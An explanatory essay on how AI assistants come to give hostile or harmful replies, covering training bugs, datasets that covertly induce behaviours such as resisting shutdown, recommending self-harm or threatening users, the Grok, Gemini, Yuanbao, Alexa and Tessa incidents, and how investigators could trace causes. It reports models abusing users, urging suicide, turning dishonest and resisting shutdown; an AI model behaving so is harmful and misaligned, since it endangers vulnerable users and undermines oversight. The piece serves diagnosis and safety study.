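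A bug in the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 rewarded the model for text that human raters scored low. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. According to *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, the script of a video by a blogger called Writer, OpenAI's paper described the episode under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". If the raters had reserved their lowest scores for threats, the same error would presumably have produced a model that wrote fluent threats.

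### Harmless-looking data with unexpected effects

A developer can look for insecure code or a reversed sign, but some harmful data contains nothing obviously wrong. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that number sequences written by a model could pass on its favourite animal, and that misalignment could spread in a similar way.

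*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reported 6,575 datasets with hidden effects of this kind. Researchers had previously known of only dozens. The team, from Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, wanted enough examples to test theories about what training will do to a model.

The researchers chose eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed, speaking like someone from the nineteenth century, preferring academic careers and siding with an advanced alien civilisation over humanity. They wrote 75 to 96 test questions for each. Of the 80 self-harm questions, 56 described ordinary distress, such as loneliness or numbness, without mentioning self-harm, so a model could fail them only by introducing the subject.

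An automated search then looked for small datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Training on a dataset had to make the behaviour more common, the data had to resemble ordinary training material, and the effect had to be hard for a reader to predict. The search tested candidates on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Different, stronger models then judged the results, which made it harder for the search to succeed by exploiting one judge's weaknesses. Of the 9,119 candidates, 72 per cent still raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. The researchers kept all of these and scored how natural and surprising each one was.

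One of the datasets for distress consisted of everyday questions unrelated to emotions. After training on it, the model answered criticism with repeated apologies. All three models that tried to predict the dataset's effect from a list of the eight behaviours chose the wrong behaviour.

Many of the effects were small. The judge gave each reply 1 for a clear example of the behaviour, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.2 for a faint one and 0 for none, and the researchers averaged these scores. For threats and self-harm, datasets from one of the main search methods averaged 0.01 to 0.04 in the initial tests. Even a low average can include replies that no user should receive: on the 80 self-harm questions, two clear recommendations of self-harm and two faint ones would give a score of 0.03.

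Ye and colleagues tested whether people could have predicted the effects by showing 64 of the datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, choosing from the eight behaviours each time, and were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86 per cent of the time.

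The model's advantage is real but easy to overstate, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets happened to cause. When only the search's target behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent, while guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent. Larger models were not always better at the task.

### What small fine-tuned models can show

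Experiments like these can show that harmless-looking data can change a model in a harmful way, and whether the effect comes from the data or from one unusual model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the datasets they had found. Seventy-two per cent of the datasets had the same effect in all five models, compared with 53 per cent of the most surprising datasets.

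These tests cannot show how often this happens in products. The search targeted troublesome data, much as *WeirdChat* targeted troublesome prompts. A commercial model learns from far more than 150 examples, and other training may dilute or hide an effect. None of the tests with these datasets went beyond one question and one answer.

Some of the effects may not be specific to the datasets. Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data also raised some behaviours above their normal rates. They therefore released an extended collection of 6,915 datasets for 18 behaviours, using a stricter rule that compared each dataset with random samples of ordinary training data. When they retrained the small model on 540 of these datasets, only 66 per cent passed again.

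### Has this caused a public incident?

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a hostile reply from a released assistant to emergent misalignment or to a dataset with hidden effects. Training has had other unwanted effects on released models, including the flattery that followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is the nearest documented case involving ordinary-looking data. Ye and colleagues report that data meant to teach it business skills made it more dishonest, a different fault from threatening users, and that Anthropic discovered this only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

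Wang and colleagues found behaviour much closer to a sudden hostile reply in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used only for internal evaluations. OpenAI had trained it to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and information about self-harm. It then began to offer such material unprompted. On the 44 test questions, 7 per cent of its replies were misaligned. About half of those recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions.

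The researchers didn't know before they ran the tests that the model could suggest suicide to someone who had asked for ordinary advice. Further training on harmless human-written data made this behaviour up to three times as common. OpenAI had meant the model to be obedient, which didn't require it to make such suggestions.

Gemini's message to the student in Michigan could have had a similar origin, but outsiders cannot test this. They would need the training data and copies of the model saved before and after each training stage. They could then find the stage that made the hostile reply more likely and repeat it without the suspected data.

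## What if the fault lies in the software around the model?

A model's weights are only one part of a product. Other software supplies the system prompt, assembles the context, runs the model, samples its output tokens and controls which features are on. A change to any of these can make an assistant hostile or strange even if its weights stay the same.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, linked Jewish surnames with hatred of white people and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into saying more, and that other users got it to write violent sexual stories.

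Those users had asked for abuse, so much of the episode falls outside the definition of a sudden hostile reply. But Grok sometimes brought up Nazi material without being asked, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI traced the behaviour to an update it had made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that prepares the model's input, and it accidentally added a set of old, discarded instructions. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3.13 pm, a little over 16 hours after the update. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said that no other service using Grok's models had the fault.

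Some of the eleven old instructions were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. To find the ones that mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, and it blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response". The third was to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

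None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. Their effect depended on the rest of the model's input. In a cheerful thread about football, they would probably have produced a cheerful reply. If someone tagged Grok below a series of hateful posts, the input contained those posts and an instruction to match their tone. xAI concluded that the lines made Grok give earlier posts priority over its "core values" and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

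Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, points out that a system prompt can only nudge a model, whereas a line of ordinary program code is a precise command. This makes a bad instruction in a prompt hard to spot by reading it. Someone reviewing the three lines would have had to run the model on hateful threads to see the problem.

xAI did that afterwards. It deleted the old instructions, reorganised the code and tested Grok on simulations of the posts and threads that had brought out the hateful replies. It also added monitoring and new checks before release, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

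xAI had already tightened its control over Grok's instructions two months earlier. In May 2025 Grok answered questions about a baseball pitcher's pay, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Reviewing edits to the prompt does little to stop other code from adding instructions to it, which xAI says happened in July.

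The July posts soon caused another problem. Grok 4, a newer model, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Like the Alexa that read out a vandalised encyclopedia page, it had retrieved text that nobody had checked, but this text was about an earlier Grok's output. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI responded by adding an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

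### Could a few instructions have done this?

Journalists first suspected a different line, which xAI had added to Grok's published system prompt over the weekend of 4 July. It told Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. NPR reported that xAI removed the line on 8 July. But according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still encouraged such claims if they had "empirical evidence" behind them. So xAI evidently did not consider that line the main cause.

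The lines that xAI did blame are harder for outsiders to examine. The programmer Simon Willison could not find the one about offending people in the history of Grok's published prompts (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). Its absence is consistent with xAI's explanation that old code inserted it from elsewhere, but outsiders therefore can't use the public record to confirm when Grok received it.

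Some observers doubted that a change of prompt could explain Grok's behavior. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely, though he spoke before xAI published its full account (Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*). The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding the published line to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior.

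Musk also pointed to the model. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative). A foundation model is the general model on which a company builds its products. His remark is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model.

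There is good evidence that prompts can change the opinions Grok expresses. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters gave Grok xAI's system prompts from different dates and asked it 41 political questions. Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but with the early July prompt it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

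However, a shift in political opinion is a much smaller change than praise for Hitler, and the test did not include the three lines that xAI blamed. A closer comparison is with the private version of Grok, whose users reported no such behaviour while the public bot was posting abuse, according to thezvi. If the two versions used the same weights, the difference must have come from what surrounded the model.

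Both sides may be partly right, since the old instructions could have triggered the behaviour in a model whose training made it unusually susceptible. xAI's ablations could show that removing the lines stopped the abuse, but not that another company's model would have reacted the same way. To test that, researchers could give the same hateful threads to Grok and another model, each with and without the lines. If only Grok with the lines became abusive, both the model and the instructions were necessary. xAI published no figures from its ablations, so outsiders had to rely largely on screenshots, which may omit instructions a user hid in a message.

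### Errors in choosing tokens

Software faults can also occur after the context is ready, while a company's chips run the model and choose its tokens. ChatGPT had such a fault on 20 February 2024. It wrote words that don't exist and sentences that stopped halfway, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024).

A language model handles each token as a number. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that a change meant to improve the service introduced a bug in the step that chooses these numbers. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics processors, so ChatGPT chose slightly wrong numbers, which corresponded to words that made no sense together. OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and ChatGPT was operating normally about seven and a half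 hours later.

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes the first as a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts, which gave worse replies. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing.

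The second fault, a configuration error on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who wrote in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious mistakes.

The third fault could drop the most probable token. Anthropic's chips calculated probabilities in one number format and did some later operations in a more precise one, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In late August they rewrote the code, believed they had solved the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only with some model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

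This bug was particularly hard to investigate because it could vanish when engineers turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so rerunning a user's conversation did not reliably reproduce the fault, even with the same context and weights.

### What "a glitch" would look like

The token errors at OpenAI and Anthropic produced nonsense, stray characters and broken code rather than coherent abuse. Faulty arithmetic is unrelated to what words mean, so it wouldn't make insults more likely than other unsuitable words.

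A single faulty token could in principle start an attack that the model then continues by itself. Anthropic's third fault allows a rough estimate of how often this might happen. If the most likely token has a probability of $p_{\text{max}}$ and disappears, the software rescales the others:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1-p_{\text{max}}}$$

Suppose a polite opening has a probability of 0.97, another acceptable opening 0.02, and a hostile one 0.0001. If a bug removes the polite opening, the probability of the other acceptable one rises to about 0.67 and that of the hostile one to about 0.0033. The hostile opening is then 33 times as likely as before, but for each reply that starts with it, about 300 would start with something else. A bug of this kind that caused a hostile reply would therefore probably cause many more that were merely odd, and users would complain about those too. Anthropic's software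 also normally discards the least likely tokens, which could remove the hostile opening in this example.

Anthropic says its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, such as a bad token. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, and it now checks for unexpected characters when it releases new software.

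Gemini's message to the student in Michigan was grammatical and directed at him, so an arithmetic fault is unlikely to have caused it, but other software faults could have. Grok's abuse was coherent because its fault added meaningful text to the context. A routing error could also produce fluent abuse by sending a user to the wrong model, such as the internal version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request, which began to insult people unprompted. There is no sign that this has happened in public. But a company that blames a glitch should be able to say whether the fault changed the context, the choice of model or the choice of tokens.

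### A camera feature interrupts a child's story

In a hybrid assistant, a small routing error can produce an alarming sentence. In March 2026 Christine Hosterman of Texas complained about an exchange between Alexa+ and her four-year-old daughter. The girl had asked for a silly story and then started telling her own about a princess. Hosterman said Alexa interrupted with "Hold that thought, I'd love to see what you're wearing", NDTV reports. When the girl answered that she was wearing a skirt, Alexa allegedly asked to see it.

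Amazon said that Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to launch a feature that describes what the device's camera sees. Hindustan Times' *Mom accuses Amazon's Alexa* calls the feature "Show and Tell". Amazon said the camera never turned on because the feature doesn't work when a child's profile is in use. Dave Hatter, a technology expert, suspected that a person was steering the conversation, but Amazon said it was "functionally impossible" for employees to insert themselves into one.

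Amazon's explanation is plausible. An adult who wanted an opinion on an outfit might find "I'd love to see what you're wearing" friendly, and it would be a natural way to introduce the camera feature that Alexa was trying to open. Amazon did not say which of the girl's words had sounded like a request, or whether a language model or a template supplied the sentence. Either way, the sentence was disturbing because the listener was a small child who had not asked for the feature.

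With a blunter script, the same error might have produced only the message "Show and Tell is not available", which is puzzling but not frightening. After Alexa's unexplained laughter in 2018, Amazon made it announce that it was about to laugh, but in the Show and Tell error the announcement itself was the alarming part.

The safeguard controlled the camera but did not stop Alexa from talking about it. Amazon has since changed the response, so if Alexa detects a request for this feature while a child's profile is in use, it says the feature isn't available. This should prevent a repeat of the conversation, though Alexa could still mistake part of a story for a request.

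Hosterman was not satisfied. She objected that Alexa had recognised her daughter as a child and that, "with or without the child profile, it should not have been asking that", even if the camera stayed off. Amazon partly conceded this by later changing what Alexa says to children.

When Hosterman confronted Alexa, it apologised, called its response "confusing and inappropriate" and said it had no visual capabilities. But she later told a commenter on Facebook that the family had always kept the camera off, so the device evidently had one. An assistant's apology is another reply to the latest message, and it may not be reliable evidence of what went wrong.

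The exchange was not strictly a hostile reply, but a similar misfire could produce one if it triggered a comic-insult feature and a language model wrote an insult to fit the user's conversation.

### Tessa and the replies its designers never wrote

Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, changed more fundamentally while keeping its name. Researchers at several American universities, including Washington University and Stanford, built it as a scripted assistant. They wrote a decision tree of answers to questions about body image, weight and food, and tested the program in a clinical trial. In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began offering Tessa on its website.

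The software company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA. Later in 2022, Cass added a component that could generate new answers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had consulted NEDA and that it thought Tessa was still using the original script. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the company had kept to its contract.

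In May 2023, after news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, many people tested Tessa on its website. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years (Michigan Public, 2023). Some users received advice about losing weight. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, asked Tessa questions her patients might ask at the start of treatment. She told the Houston Herald that the dieting advice she got contradicted any treatment for an eating disorder and would support the symptoms. NEDA took the chatbot offline within days (Morris, 2023).

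Tessa's advice was dangerous, though not hostile, because people with eating disorders were likely to read it. The same advice might have been unremarkable on a general health website. Rauws said Cass had restricted the component to authoritative sources, and that the answers came with disclaimers and a recommendation to see a healthcare provider. Those precautions would help against false information, but dieting advice from a respectable source can still harm someone with an eating disorder.

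Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a professor of psychiatry at Washington University who had helped develop Tessa, told the Houston Herald that the advice was not part of her team's program and that she didn't yet know how it had got there. The same article said that Tessa did not use generative AI. That had been true of the original version, whose decision tree did not contain the offending sentences.

The clinical trial was no longer a reliable guide either, because it had tested a program that could give only the answers its designers had written. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. They could check the scripted answers by reading every branch of the decision tree, but they could not check generated answers that way, because the program produces them only when a user asks a question.

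## Why can some failures be traced to a cause and others not?

xAI could explain why Grok turned abusive because it had the discarded instructions, the code that had inserted them and a way to run the bot without them. Google and Tencent have published nothing comparable about the insults that their chatbots, Gemini and Yuanbao, sent to people who wanted routine help. Outsiders know what the chatbots wrote and part of what the users had typed, and they have to judge every explanation on that.

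### Gemini's message to a student

The Gemini chat took place on 13 November 2024. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, it began with a question about the challenges older adults face in earning an income after retirement. Over about 20 exchanges, the student pasted in questions from an assignment, many of them multiple choice and some about the abuse of elderly people. Gemini answered them normally.

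Comment105, a user of the discussion site lemm.ee, copied out the last prompt in full. It contained two true-or-false statements. One was that nearly 10 million American children live in a household headed by a grandparent, around 20 per cent of them without their parents. The other was that people's social networks begin to expand as they age. A question number, a note that the question was worth one point, and the word "Listen" on its own line separated the two. Commenters on Slashdot's *Google AI Gemini Threatens College Student* (2024) noticed that Google's page for the chat hid most of the prompt until a reader expanded it, which may be why some people thought the student had asked no question.

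Gemini responded to neither statement. It addressed the student as "human", called him "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and asked him to die. His sister, who was sitting next to him, posted screenshots on Reddit. Information Age's *Please die* reports that she also posted a link to the chat on Google's own service, so the screenshots are very unlikely to be forged.

Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is an odd word for a grammatical message with a consistent theme, though the message didn't answer the question. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reproduces a statement on X in which Google called the reply "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing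 the chat while it investigated.

Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reports that the investigation found no systemic problem, but that Google could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply. The student denied provoking it. Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about manipulation, and it did not blame the student when Al-Sibai asked about the incident for *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*.

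None of these statements gives a technical cause, as Pplware's *Gemini insultou estudante e pediu-lhe que morresse* later pointed out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, revised its risk disclosures to investors only in general terms at the next filing.

### Did anyone reproduce it?

On 15 November other users opened the shared chat and continued it from the hostile message. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm*, which relies on posts on X, reports that one user replied "But I don't want to". Gemini produced several drafts in response. Some urged the user to die anyway, and the app eventually offered a crisis service instead. A Slashdot commenter reported that Gemini refused to answer when asked in the same chat why it had written the message.

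These were continuations of the chat, so the attack was already part of the context and made another more likely. To repeat the original event, someone would have to remove the hostile message, resubmit the student's last prompt from the same point and count how often the reply turned hostile. Google's plan to stop people from continuing the chat was sensible, but it would also have removed the easiest way to run this test.

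One user on X said the hostile replies came "pretty often" when the input ended with an extra space, and stopped after a short wait or a switch to another account. PPC Land doesn't make clear whether this person was repeating the original prompt or continuing the chat. If switching accounts did make a difference, part of the cause may have been which server or model version handled the request, or a fix that Google was introducing at the time.

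An extra space is a more plausible cause than it sounds. In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a developer reports that a later Gemini model, given the same image-reading prompt at a temperature of 0, missed three objects in 80 per cent of the scans, although it had never missed them in 15 to 20 earlier runs. The difference was a space at the end of the prompt. This shows that an invisible character can change a reply, but missing objects in an image is very different from wishing someone dead.

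### Testing the explanations for Gemini's message

Chance almost certainly played some part, since chatbots normally draw their tokens at random. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe language models as probabilistic and state that Gemini may sometimes break the rules, "especially in response to challenging prompts". But a quiz about grandparents is not a challenging prompt, and the earlier sampling arithmetic showed that unlucky draws at every word can't plausibly produce a long, coherent attack.

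Google called the abusive reply "isolated", but that doesn't show how much was due to chance. If this exact chat would have ended in abuse one time in ten, the reply would still look isolated, because only one person had ever had that chat. A reply with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in every chat would look isolated too. The only way to distinguish these cases is to run the same chat many times.

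The wording fits the context rather well. The chat had been about ageing and elder abuse, and people who resent the old call them a burden and a waste of resources. One suggestion in *Why is Gemini telling the user to die?* is that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse. That would explain the insults, but the last prompt didn't ask for an example, and an example of elder abuse wouldn't normally begin by addressing a "human". Another suggestion on the same page, which would explain that word, is that Gemini was continuing a familiar science fiction plot in which a person asks a machine repetitive questions until it snaps.

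An operator could test whether the subject or the repetition contributed more to the hostility. It could replace the questions about abuse with equally repetitive ones about geology, or keep the subject and have the student write naturally instead of pasting in a quiz. If the first change ended the hostility and the second didn't, the subject mattered more. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

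Training data explains how Gemini could write the message, but not so much why it did so at that point, because the same data also shaped the polite answers earlier in the chat. Someone might have planted the passage on the web for models to learn. An earlier page with the same words would be strong evidence of that, but nobody appears to have found one. Gemini also wrote similar new sentences when the chat continued, which memorised text alone would not explain.

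Most theories that Gemini was manipulated start from the word "Listen" in the chat. Some readers thought it came from a hidden audio recording that told Gemini what to write. A simpler explanation is that it was the label of a button for hearing the quiz question read aloud, and the student copied it along with the text. One contributor to *Gemini AI tells the user to die* (2024), a discussion on the Tom's Hardware forum, typed "Listen" into Gemini, which seemed to try to connect to YouTube Music. The same contributor pointed out that on the day of the chat Google had begun to let paying subscribers upload files to a Gem, a custom version of Gemini. Such a file could have contained the instruction. A Slashdot commenter believed that users could share only part of a chat, in which case the instruction might have been in an earlier part that wasn't shared.

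But Google could have checked. According to its privacy page, as quoted by another Slashdot commenter, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours even when a user has turned off the activity history, and the chat was circulating within two days. Given how much criticism Google faced, it would have had good reason to mention an instruction if it had found one. Its remark to Fox Business leaves manipulation possible, but the only public evidence for it is one stray word.

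There is no evidence that a person at Google typed the message. Some Reddit users asked ChatGPT and Gemini what had gone wrong, and PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* quotes Gemini's suggestion of a "temporary glitch". Gemini had no access to records of the original request, so its explanation was a guess.

### Yuanbao and the broken emoji button

Yuanbao is a chatbot that tens of millions of people use each day through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. On 2 January 2026 a user called Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording on RedNote, a Chinese social network, complaining that Yuanbao had insulted them twice within two hours. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) reports that Jianghan wanted working code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks.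 Yuanbao called the request stupid, told Jianghan to "get lost" and suggested using a plugin instead. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports Jianghan's claim that the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language.

Many readers suspected that a fed-up employee had written the replies. Tencent immediately denied this and asked Jianghan for records of the session, according to UDN's *騰訊生成式AI大翻車！嗆使用者「天天浪費別人時間」 官方稱屬小機率異常*. After checking them, the company said that the insults were unrelated to the user's behaviour and that no human had written them. It called them "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and promised an internal investigation. The post was gone from RedNote by that Monday.

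Tencent's statement is better evidence against manipulation than anything in the Gemini case, because the company cleared the user when blaming them would have been convenient. Its denial of human involvement is also plausible, because no company could have staff write replies for so many people, though that doesn't rule out one employee interfering with one chat. Only Tencent's logs could rule that out, and the company hasn't published them.

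"Low probability" describes how often a failure happens, not why. It is also hard to reconcile with two insults in two hours. Suppose each reply had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, and each user received 50 replies. About 40,000 users would get exactly one abusive reply for every user who got exactly two. The Star found no earlier reports of Yuanbao insulting anyone. Many people would not report an insult, but the gap is so large that the two insults were probably connected. The first may have stayed in the context and made the second more likely, or the same code or request may have triggered both.

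*Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) quotes an unnamed industry analyst who guessed that Yuanbao had learned the abusive language from programmers' notes in contaminated training data. The insults read like those of an impatient programmer, but if bad data were the main cause, other people making similar requests should also have received abusive replies. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that multiple users had shared screenshots, which would support the analyst, but Business Insider and The Star describe a single user. Whether one user or several were affected matters more to the diagnosis than the wording of the insults.

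The public also doesn't know which model was responsible. Yuanbao had offered DeepSeek's R1 alongside Tencent's own Hunyuan since the previous year, so the fault might lie in a model that Tencent hadn't trained.

### An insult in a New Year greeting

About six weeks later, on the eve of the Chinese New Year, a lawyer in Xi'an gave Yuanbao a photograph of himself and asked for a greeting image that suited his profession. 김, a reporter for the South Korean news site donga.com, writes that the lawyer asked for five rounds of changes and then scolded Yuanbao for the design. In the next image, an obscene insult replaced the words "Happy New Year".

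Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed abnormal output during a multi-turn conversation. Tencent said it had corrected the problem, as TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) also notes. The lawyer complained that the apology came only as a comment under a post, and that he couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written it.

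This explanation is slightly more informative than January's because it points to the earlier turns. Context is also the best candidate on the public evidence, since the insult came immediately after a rebuke, and people in human writing often answer a rebuke rudely. But repeated rejection led Google's Gemma models to write despairingly about themselves rather than attack the user, so rejection alone doesn't predict this outcome. Chance could have determined whether the insult appeared after the fifth correction or not at all. The reports contain no evidence of a hidden instruction or a human author, and nothing that would link the insult to particular training data.

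Failures in generated images can be harder to trace because two models may be involved. In many products, a language model writes a description of the picture, including any lettering, and a separate image model draws it. If Yuanbao works this way, the description would show which model introduced the insult. A filter that checks only text would also miss words inside a picture.

### What an investigator would need

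Tracing a failure starts with the exact context the model received, down to the last space, including the system prompt, uploaded files and anything the software retrieved. A screenshot contains almost none of this, so support staff ask for an identifier that leads to the stored request. A user of the code editor Cursor who reported a bizarre reply on the company's forum, in *Gemini response go nuts* (2025), was asked for the ID of the exact message. A reply on Google's developer forum was less careful. In *Gemini 3.1 Went Off The Rails*, spinalpandora50 suspected that a very long conversation had broken the model. The reply called this "absolutely correct" and only then asked for the IDs that engineers needed to investigate.

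Stored requests can also show whether the reply belonged to the conversation. hCaptcha, a company that makes tests to tell people from bots, examined Gemini's coding tools and warned that managing conversation data in such services is so complex that privacy bugs could easily arise. In the worst case, such a bug could send one user a reply meant for another, perhaps someone who had asked for a villain's speech. Nothing indicates that this happened to the student, but the possibility is a good reason to check the log before theorising about the model.

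The investigator also needs an unchanged copy of the model version that was running at the time. Companies replace their models often, and a test on this month's version may not show how last month's behaved. In the Gemini case, even the version is uncertain. Contributors to the Tom's Hardware forum could only presume that the student wasn't using the Pro model.

Investigators also need the sampling settings: the temperature, the rule for discarding unlikely tokens and, if the software recorded it, the seed that fixed its random choices. With the same seed and the same arithmetic, the software should produce the same reply. But the arithmetic can vary with the other requests a server is processing, so an exact replay may fail.

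Filter logs can show why a message wasn't blocked, but not why the model wrote it. Google says that Gemini has safety filters, yet the message reached the student. The filter may have given the message a low score, given it a high score just below the blocking threshold, or never run. Each of these failures would need a different repair.

Then the investigator reruns the request. If a hostile reply has probability $p$ on each run, the number of runs $n$ needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one is:

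$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million.

Comparing versions of the context also requires many runs. Suppose 10,000 runs with the student's questions about elder abuse produced 20 hostile replies, and 10,000 without them produced 2. If the questions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 8,000 such experiments. The investigator could therefore be fairly confident that the questions contributed, whereas counts of 3 and 1 would be very weak evidence.

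The pattern of results also helps to distinguish between the other explanations. If hostility appears in many unrelated chats, the training is a more likely cause than any one context. A fault confined to one group of servers suggests a problem in the surrounding software, and a hidden instruction would appear in the stored request. If the logs contain no record of the model generating the text, it may have come from a person or another program.

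### Checking a page instead

A newspaper traced the heartbeat passage that Alexa read out in 2019 using only its wording and Wikipedia's public edit history. The edit history records the exact text, the time of each change and the account or internet address behind it. Anyone can consult it without Amazon's permission and without rerunning the system. It identifies where the words came from, though not how they reached Alexa.

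A language model has no equivalent of an edit history. Training on a sentence slightly changes a vast number of weights that other sentences have also changed, and the weights contain no record of which text changed them. The closest substitute is the operator's log of the context, which is private and may be gone within days.

The choice of system therefore affects how much there is to investigate. Kakar et al. (2024), in *Jill Watson*, tested teaching assistants that answer students' questions about a course by giving them insulting prompts disguised as course questions. A version built on OpenAI's ready-made assistant service produced more toxic text than their own ChatGPT-based one, which more often replied that it didn't know. They left out the older, scripted version because its templated replies "cannot be toxic". That is reasonable for templates that someone has read, but it wouldn't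 hold for a scripted assistant that reads out web pages or sentences typed by strangers.

| | Scripted assistant | Language model | Hybrid assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the sentence | A developer, web writer or other user, before the request | No person; the model composes it during the request | Either, sometimes both within one answer |
| Repeatability | High while the stored text and the recognised request stay the same | Often low; a rare reply may take thousands of runs to reappear | High for quoted text, lower for generated text |
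| Traceability | Good if the source is known; a public edit history is open to anyone | Poor for outsiders; the operator can test parts of the context | Depends on whether the logs show where each sentence came from |
| Repair | Correct or delete the text and every saved copy | Change the context, filter or training, then measure the rate again | Repair the faulty part, then test the parts together |
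| Users affected | Everyone who reaches the bad text until someone removes it | Perhaps one for any given wording, though all users share the same weights | One or many, depending on the faulty part |
| Typical warning signs | Complaints with identical wording; a recent change to a source | Odd or drifting replies earlier in the chat, but often none | A feature that starts unasked; a change of style within one answer |

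### Deleting a page and blocking a reply

If a scripted assistant reads out a vandalised passage, deleting that passage and every saved copy fully fixes the problem for that source. The assistant can't compose the passage itself, so users won't hear it again. Another page may contain something just as bad, but that is a separate fault with a different origin and has to be fixed separately.

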